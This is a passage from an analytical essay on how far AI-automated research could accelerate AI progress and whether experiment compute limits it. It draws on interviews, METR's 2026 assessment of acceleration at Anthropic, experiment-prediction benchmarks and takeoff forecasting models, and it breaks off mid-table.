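Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, held in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same abilities but thought 30 times as fast. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips.

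The researchers estimated how long one of their own past projects would have taken, and then how long the company would need for 3, 10 and 30 years' worth of normal progress. The interviewers also asked how much particular improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project:

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
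|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× to 3× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5× to 2× | less than for bugs | more than for bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2× to 5× | 2× to 4× | 10× |
| 4 | 2.5× to 10× | 2× to 5× | 2× to 5× | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3× to 10× | 1.05× | 1.10× to 1.15× | 1.15× to 1.20× |

Forethought sums up the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times and stresses how unsure the researchers were. They disagreed even more about the experiments themselves. Multiplying the last three columns gives about 1.4 for Researcher 5 and 40 to 200 for Researcher 3. Researcher 3's own overall estimate is lower than that, so the gains must overlap or something else must limit progress.

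One interviewee thought that competent researchers already choose experiments close to optimally, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that abundant AI labor might find more of them.

This is weak evidence. The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks, and think the five best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The hypothetical copies were also no more talented than the people they replaced, so the answers reflect the value of more time to think rather than more talent. The answers also vary too much to show which economic model fits better. If having 30 copies of everyone is worth about 5.5 times the labor (λ = 0.5), total labor rises about 160-fold. Overall progress is then about 11 times faster under Greenblatt's formula and about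 3 times faster under a CES function with ρ = −0.4.

Davidson cites a survey about talent in which the median guess was a sixfold gain if everyone matched a company's best researcher. Some of that gain would come from faster coding and better management, so it isn't all saved compute. Epoch AI's 2024 interviews are less relevant because they were about which tasks make up AI research and when AI might automate them.

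Participants in the 2025 Georgetown workshop also disagreed about how far research skill can improve. In the workshop report, Toner and colleagues list as an open question whether AI could far exceed people at tasks such as experimental design. Some participants' reasoning implied that AI would make research 10 times more productive, then 100 and then 1,000. Others expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that AI couldn't yet do. The report suggests tracking how much compute companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI, since this would show how far their leaders trust its judgment.

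### A company that thinks fifty times more slowly

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other end, by asking how much worse a company would do with worse researchers. They imagine three companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
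| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median at a leading company | today's mix, after rapid hiring | the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

SlowCorp is an imagined company whose staff think 50 times more slowly than people do, so they do only a week's worth of thinking in a year. AutomatedCorp is another, with AI researchers who think 50 times faster. Readers are meant to ignore practical problems such as fitting a long training run into one week.

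Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp again multiplies thinking time by 50 and improves the staff, but it increases headcount 50-fold instead of fivefold, to allow for the smaller benefit of each extra person. He concludes that, with no more compute, AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times faster.

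Like Greenblatt's earlier example of a company whose staff think ten times more slowly, this challenges anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would barely beat NormalCorp. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could also argue that thinking faster would hardly help them, but they would be wrong.

Complementary inputs could again explain the difference. A commenter on *Slow corporations* raised another problem, which is that SlowCorp doesn't know how to use its 625,000 chips per researcher because the whole field has developed its methods around a much lower ratio. If researchers had always been this slow, companies would have automated far more of their tuning and learned to finish large training runs in a day. SlowCorp would still be behind in that case, but by an unknown amount.

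This objection seriously weakens the tenfold figure, because part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from the sudden change rather than from slow thinking. AutomatedCorp would have decades of thinking time to adapt to its own unusual ratio, so a similar penalty needn't reduce its gain. But without a reliable figure for SlowCorp's loss, the estimate of AutomatedCorp's gain has no basis.

Another commenter raised the problem of ideas that fail at scale, and guessed that developers typically test new training algorithms with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute. The commenter quoted the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who said that people have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is choosing among them "under very imperfect information". His remark supports both sides, because good judgment is valuable in making that choice, but even the best judges lack information that only a large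 run provides.

One reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model. A training run of 10^25 FLOP might be a thousandth the size of the largest run the company could otherwise do. Making up the difference would take a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate, or under three months at 20 times that rate. This works only if models of that size are capable enough for the research that matters.

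### How well people and models predict results

If talent lets researchers skip experiments, experts should be able to predict which of two ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 45 pairs of ideas from published papers. For each pair, five specialists from a pool of 25 in language processing judged which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks.

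The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. The best specialist on each topic averaged 60%, but the team chose those specialists by their scores on the same questions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4%, while models without this training did no better than chance on the full test set.

The result is weaker evidence against the argument from skill than it seems. The team chose difficult pairs, and each judgment took only about nine minutes. Researchers deciding what to do next in their own projects know much more. The trained model also beat the experts by only seven pairs. It still got 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so past results do contain useful information about new ideas.

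Newer models predict the effects of ordinary engineering changes fairly well. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose changes to programs for eight Kaggle competitions, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict the new scores. Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49).

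That is enough to save a lot of compute. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest gives, on average, 70% of the gain from the best available idea. With 100 candidates, running only that idea would gain about as much as running 16 at random and keeping the best. If the model explained only a tenth of the variation, running its top idea would gain about as much as running two or three at random and keeping the best.

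The second case may be closer to frontier research. Runs in the study lasted at most 15 minutes, and accuracy varied greatly between tasks. The team also asked that half of the changes worsen the score, which probably made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart than they are among the ideas a lab is waiting to test.

Bansal and colleagues also found that every model underestimated large effects, which they treat as a calibration problem. Opus 5.5, for example, forecast about 1.2 standard deviations for a change of two. But a forecaster who is unsure should make cautious predictions. With an R² of 0.49, perfectly calibrated forecasts would average about 1.0 for such a change, so Opus 5.5's forecasts were, if anything, slightly too large.

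### Where the ability to predict comes from

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours (roughly $340,000 at $2 per GPU-hour). They asked AI models to rank new experiments by how much each would help, with and without records of earlier experiments. Across five research settings, records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between forecasts and results from 0.51 to 0.77.

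The records mattered more than the quality of the forecaster. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at low effort increased the correlation to 0.89.

So a good part of what looks like skill is knowledge from earlier experiments. This weakens the case for replacing compute with talent, especially in new areas of research with no records to learn from. But a laboratory already has records of its past experiments, and every AI researcher could read all of them, which no person can. Some of the knowledge also carries over between projects. Records from other pretraining projects raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in projects with no records of their own.

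Better forecasts improve actual research, but the gains are smaller. Wang and colleagues simulated choosing three experiments in each of eight rounds, and the best improvement found was 16% larger with records from the same setting.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added this kind of selection to a working research agent. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs and a language model picked one to run. With 24 hours on one chip per task, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result. The score reached 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing, which counted toward the 24 hours. Both versions matched the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24.

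Foster and colleagues also tried running every candidate and keeping the best, without counting the extra compute. This scored 0.748, so thinking alone achieved about 40% of the possible gain, and thinking plus pilot experiments achieved about 70%. Even perfect choices would have helped only moderately, because the candidates were limited to the agent's own ideas.

### Skill, luck and access to compute

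Some famous researchers may just have been lucky, so their records may overstate the value of talent. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers each test ten ideas, and each idea has a 5% chance of success. They will average half a success each, but about 12 of them will have three or more, at least six times the average. If their employers then give these 12 researchers ten times as much compute as their colleagues, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 implies that they will go on to achieve 2.8 times as much, even though they are no more able.

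A fair comparison therefore gives everyone the same compute. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* did this to measure how well models and people design and interpret experiments, which is one part of *research taste* (judgment about what is worth investigating). It compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight problems. A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it matches the score of the best expert attempt at a problem with half as much GPU time.

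The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4. This is the most direct evidence that better researchers need less compute. If a multiplier of 2.3 applied to a whole laboratory, it would raise the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from about 6 to 13.

The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The final scores of these models, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months. So far, better judgment has helped models reach a given result sooner more than it has helped them surpass it, and a laboratory in a software intelligence explosion would need to do both.

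The models still have weaknesses that waste compute. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. Models have also been worse than human researchers at planning ablations. In *AblationBench* (2025), ten doctoral students proposed ablations for papers whose results they couldn't see. Their plans scored 0.66 out of 1 for agreement with the ablations the papers' authors had run, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4.

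*TasteVal* provides little evidence about original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the AI models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the human experts' submissions either, so the problems may not have required one. A multiplier measured on such small problems may also not apply to near-frontier experiments, where even a very good researcher has few earlier results to draw on.

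## Observed acceleration at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Tests like *TasteVal* use problems that fit on one chip. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the closest look at how more research labor affects a leading laboratory. Over the preceding year, AI had taken on a large part of Anthropic's research work. If compute for experiments had already tightly limited progress, the extra labor should have done little to speed it up.

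### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to two to three full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes, however, that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

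METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public evidence of acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate depends heavily on when the new trend is assumed to begin. In Anthropic's figures from April 2026, progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and more than four times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, the next model.

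When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7.

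METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which would be the most useful information for assessing the role of experiment compute. Access to it might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible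 interpretations.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just under 2 and said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. The agreement is some reassurance that METR didn't misread the data, but both estimates come from Anthropic's records.

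### What METR and the staff said about compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It does not expect experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, and it sees no obvious bottleneck of any kind that would keep progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind these forecasts.

The forecast about experiments is weaker evidence against a compute limit than it sounds. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so a year without a bottleneck would be one in which the company added many more chips. METR's finding on training compute is also limited evidence, because a company can add chips for experiments while its training runs keep growing at the same rate.

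Staff named compute as a limit. One researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, and a third said Claude let them try many more experiments at the same time. These comments appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post on R&D compute.

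It makes sense that compute would come up more often once writing code takes almost no time. But this researcher was also short of ideas, which are a product of cognitive labor. Both inputs in the economic models, compute and cognitive labor, were therefore scarce, and only coding labor had become abundant. Trying ten ideas at once also takes more chips per researcher, unless the experiments are smaller or the chips were previously idle.

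### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labor speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out the larger figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

If training runs keep growing at their old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration in effective compute. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt thinks, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, because two-thirds of 2.5 plus one-third is 2. If they used to supply half, the figure is 3 times. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

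Better algorithms require experiment compute as well as labor, and Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which the two matter about equally. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labor has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a 2-to-3-fold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labor needed to sustain the new pace keeps rising. Since the human workforce grows no faster than before, AI has to supply the extra labor. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary serial labor acceleration may have reached about 10x.

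The last step is the least certain. If algorithms previously improved threefold a year, with λ = 1 and r = 2, the growth model implies that a software pace 2.5 times the old one requires 6.25 times the labor at first, about 11 times after four months, and about 32 times after a year. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits an acceleration that AI has been driving for a few months. If extra labor alone had sustained the acceleration since October 2025, researchers would now need to be about 32 times as fast. That is hard to believe, which is consistent with METR's view that something else helped at the start.

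### Staff reports and lines of code

Anthropic staff say informally that internal models now speed them up about twelvefold, which Cotra notes is close to 10. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's figure of 10 could easily be half or twice as large and people are bad at judging their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

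The twelvefold figure is also much higher than earlier estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Greenblatt thought in April that a fourfold serial acceleration was very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic staff survey and found it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Someone who produces twelve times as much code or runs twelve times as many experiments may report a twelvefold gain, even though their meetings and decisions take as long as before.

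Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid the problem in July 2026 by starting from output. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function of coding and other work gives:

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.83

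The estimate hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If the two are strong complements, additional code is worth less, but AI must also have sped up coding enormously for people to write eight times as much code in the little time they would still spend on it. These two effects nearly cancel out at eightfold output. Allowing for AI helping less with the most important code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settled on about 2.5.

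Kwa's estimate of a 2.83-fold speed-up may be too high, because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose and people may now ask for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the speed-up falls to around 2. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But if other work also became 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimate would rise to 3.2.

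With Greenblatt's exponents, a researcher speed-up of 2.5 makes software progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress a little over 1.4 times as fast. The overall figure is close to METR's estimate with all developers' models included, and well short of 1.9. Better models since the second quarter could account for some of the difference, and so could more compute.

### How much credit belongs to compute

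Both METR's 80% and Cotra's calculation become doubtful if Anthropic gave its faster researchers more chips. Tadepalli argues that it had every reason to.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive, and the company raises its R&D compute to C times what it would otherwise have had. In Greenblatt's formula, the value of one more chip is then proportional to (K/C)^0.55. It rises with K because there is more worth testing, and falls as the company adds chips. If the price of chips stays constant and each further bit of progress is worth as much as the last, the company should add chips until C equals K. Software progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

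On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from labor and 45% from compute. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

The assumption that chips always cost the same is clearly wrong, as Tadepalli concedes. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them away from final training runs and customers, and each further chip it takes is harder to spare. The table applies Greenblatt's exponents to a fivefold researcher speed-up:

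| Cost of one more chip, each time R&D compute doubles | Best increase in R&D compute | Labor's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 5 times | 55% |
| doubles | 1.8 times | 78% |
| rises 2.5-fold | 1.6 times | 81% |
| quadruples | 1.4 times | 85% |

Barlark writes that AI's share would reach 80% at the 2.5-fold rise. The formula gives 80% only for the joint gain from labor and compute. If a fifth of the acceleration has some other cause, AI's share of the whole is about 64%. Tadepalli also calculates that if labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples, because faster researchers then need experiments even more.

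Two other explanations could defend the 80% figure. The first is that Anthropic was slow to reallocate its chips. Tadepalli finds this implausible because Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the optimal adjustment in a year, and he expects laboratories to review their use of compute every month. The second is that labor matters far more than Greenblatt's exponent implies, but AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests the opposite.

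Tadepalli's reasoning about costs is sound, but the published budgets don't show the jump he expects. Anthropic's R&D compute went from $4.1 billion in 2025 to about $6 billion in the first half of 2026, or $12 billion at an annual rate. That is nearly a threefold rise in nine months, almost exactly what steady fourfold annual growth would produce. If spending had fully adjusted to software progress at 2.5 times the old pace, R&D compute would have been 2.5 times its trend. However, the comparison combines a figure from a filing with an estimate from press reports, and it ends in June. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, so a jump may have come just as AI's contribution was growing fastest.

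Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, it would be fair to credit AI with all the acceleration that followed, and Tadepalli suspects that METR counted this way. But a laboratory that can't get more chips would gain only the part that comes from labor. Tadepalli's way of counting is the right one for judging whether software progress can accelerate on fixed hardware, and it also makes limits on R&D compute look more effective as regulation.

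### How much the figures constrain σ

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubled pace as evidence against strong versions of the compute bottleneck, which he has seen economists endorse. He changed his view only slightly on bottlenecks that take effect later, which he had always found more plausible.

How much labor the observed acceleration requires depends on σ. The next table assumes that algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, that labor and compute have equal weight, that compute stayed on its old trend, and that labor caused all of the acceleration:

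| Overall pace | Software pace | Labor needed, σ = 1 | Labor needed, σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Labor needed, σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 2.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.35 times | 5.5 times | 6.6 times | 8.7 times |
| 2.8 times | 3.7 times | 14 times | 22 times | 68 times |

METR's central estimate is compatible with every column, because nobody knows whether Anthropic's researchers are five or nine times as fast. Taken literally, the staff's twelvefold figure would give an overall pace of 2.6 at σ = 1 and 2.0 at σ = 0.71, so it fits slightly better with complements. But that figure may be several times too high, so it would be a mistake to infer σ from it.

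Lower values of σ are harder to defend. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling of 2 on software progress would limit overall progress to 1.67 times its old pace, which is below METR's estimate of 1.9 but inside its interval. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, even σ = 0.71 becomes hard to defend, because doubling overall progress would take more than 500 times the labor.

These conclusions assume that experiment compute stayed on trend. If it rose in step with labor, as Tadepalli thinks it should have, the figures don't constrain σ, since raising both inputs equally has the same effect at any σ. The required labor speed-up would also fall from 5.5 to 2.35, near Kwa's estimate and far below what the staff report. A twelvefold rise in both labor and compute would have made software progress twelve times as fast, far more than METR found. So either the staff overestimate their speed-up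 or compute rose much less than labor.

Davidson also argues that part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Such gains are stronger evidence about r than about σ. He adds that much algorithmic progress may depend on ever larger training runs, and Anthropic's runs have kept growing.

Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. During METR's visit, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Regular figures would show whether experiment compute rose above its trend as AI took over the labor, though Anthropic would still be adding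 chips during that time.

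## How forecasting models of AI takeoff treat experiment compute

METR's forecast that experiments won't hold Anthropic back covers only one year, during which the company will keep adding chips. To look further ahead, forecasters simulate *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing people. Each simulation includes an assumption about experiments, which has little effect on the results when compute keeps growing but a large effect when compute stays fixed.

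### Early models with growing compute

In 2023, Davidson built an influential takeoff model while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises. The share of tasks automated, the compute for running AI researchers and the compute for experiments together determine how much research gets done.

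The main judgment in Davidson's model was how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. With his settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which reviews earlier forecasts, reports that newer data move this date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. This shift of about a decade did not involve any change in how the model treats experiments.

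Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI development as part of the whole economy. A planner divides all investment among computing hardware, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The planner splits compute between training AI models and running them, with no separate share for experiments. A shortage of experiments can therefore appear only as a lower return on research spending.

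With its median settings, *GATE* predicts human-level AI in 2034. It represents algorithmic progress as a single number, so it can't represent algorithms that save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI warns that some surprising outputs may come from the software failing to find the best plan, and advises users to change the settings slightly and see whether the result holds.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, made fast takeoff widely known. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) holds training compute fixed. It first estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next on fixed hardware, then divides that time by a *progress multiplier*, which is how much faster software improves with AI's help.

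| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years |
| AI equal to the best human researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| AI far better than any human researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | |

The multiplier rises gradually between milestones, and the whole sequence takes about a year. Experiment compute affects the forecast through the judgments used to set the multipliers, most visibly the first one, rather than through its own equation. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them.

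AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for research experiments and 5% to 10% for running AI systems internally. The second figure has been about right so far. Anthropic used 12% of its R&D compute to run AI systems internally in July 2026, which is roughly 8% of its total compute if serving users takes a little under a third.

### One step of the loop

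Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulations for Forethought also hold compute fixed, but their equations include experiments. Research effort is a Cobb-Douglas function of AI labor and experiment compute, with equal weights in the median case. The simulations start from the scenario in Forethought's interviews, with 30 AI copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original.

Software *doubles* in this model when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that it recently doubled every three months. With their median values, the first steps go like this:

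- **Better AI.** Full automation makes software progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11.4 days.
- **More research effort.** The company now has twice the AI labor but the same compute. With labor's exponent at 0.5 and λ, the exponent for working in parallel, at 0.6, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%.
- **Diminishing returns.** Easy discoveries are scarcer after the doubling. With β at 0.25, this divides the pace by 2^0.25, or 1.19.
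- **Better AI again.** The pace is 3.5% higher overall, so the next doubling takes 11.0 days.

The returns to research effort also fall a little after each doubling, reaching zero when software can't improve any further. Progress begins to slow after about 15 doublings. Applying the rule for a full year gives roughly 35 doublings, or almost nine years of software progress at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past AI progress to software, so they would count this as about 4.4 years of AI progress.

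The model was run many times with different values. The initial speed-up ranged from 2x to 32x, and the room for further improvement ranged from 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of progress fit into one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. Requiring new models to be trained from scratch, with training runs getting shorter as progress speeds up, hardly changed these figures.

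Fixed experiment compute slows the loop most through the returns parameter. In this model, progress accelerates if that parameter, which already includes labor's exponent, is above 1. Davidson and Houlden started from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because better training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before full automation.

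Only the first number is a direct measurement of returns. The modest cut from 4 to 3 is a judgment. Halving the figure instead would have given about 0.8 after the remaining steps. Progress would then have slowed from the start, with about two years of progress in the first year instead of 4.4.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced their method in December 2025 with a model that includes growing compute and treats coding and research taste as separate skills:

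experiment throughput = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

K is experiment compute and L is coding labor, both adjusted for diminishing returns. The median value of ρ is about −0.15, which makes compute and labor slight complements. This estimate is based on AI researchers' answers to hypothetical questions, such as how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The answers leave enormous uncertainty, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 for the speed-up from unlimited coding labor.

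Adding experiment compute moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder back by about a year. Several changes, including this one, together made the date about five years later than in the AI 2027 model. Lowering the estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated had a larger effect, adding about two years.

Compute limits coding in this model much more than it limits taste. As coding labor grows, experiment throughput approaches a ceiling. Research taste multiplies the whole of that throughput, so an AI with twice the taste gets twice as much from the same experiments. The AI Futures Project calls it a *taste-only singularity* if improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's research speed-up quicker than the last. The ratio between one doubling time and the next is:

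2^(β/m − 1)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m is how many times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Lifland's median values in December were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling took 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of his simulations the doublings got faster.

The latest version of the model, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), simulates the leading AI model's training run. Previously, a new algorithm immediately raised the value of all the training compute a company had ever used. Now the company benefits only after spending compute on training with the new algorithm, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. In a version with continuous training, cutting a company's R&D compute to a tenth makes takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 would give a slowdown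 of only 2.8 times, but it covers experiments alone, while this cut also reduces final training runs and the number of AI researchers.

Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the model it simplifies. It combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, with labor given only 12% to 35% of the total weight. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is mid-2032. Changing labor's weight hardly moves that date, because labor and compute are both growing quickly.

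Most of that growth in research comes from compute. With parameters at the middle of Kwa's ranges, a hundredfold increase in labor from automation multiplies research output by less than 3. He projects that compute will grow roughly 200-fold by mid-2032, which multiplies output by almost 40. His finding that labor's weight matters little therefore doesn't apply to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

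### If compute growth slows

The compute that drives these forecasts may not arrive on schedule. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. They assumed that better algorithms come from experiment compute alone, with no contribution from labor. If experiments and training keep the same shares of R&D compute, then:

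growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

The growth rates are logarithmic. The parameter e measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute and is estimated at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The parameter r measures the returns to research effort. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues based their compute forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI has to succeed in 80% of attempts, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slow growth. For example, if a goal is four years away on the old trend and growth halves after one year, the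 remaining three years of progress take six, so the goal is reached three years late. A goal two years away would be reached one year late.

The delays could be longer, because extra training compute may lengthen the horizon less at larger scales. Allowing for this raises the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. But the evidence for this diminishing effect comes from only two families of models.

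Whitfill and colleagues point out that leaving out labor rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. When they added human researchers, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. However, this check assumes that staff grow 1.6-fold a year. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and AI labor began growing tenfold, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 28% with two-thirds of the weight in research on labor, as in their check, or by about 38% with two-thirds on compute. The forecast of long delays therefore assumes that AI doesn't take over much of the research.

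The models differ in what experiment compute can limit and in how their builders chose the key value:

| Model | Compute | How experiment compute enters | Main parameter for the bottleneck | Basis for its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
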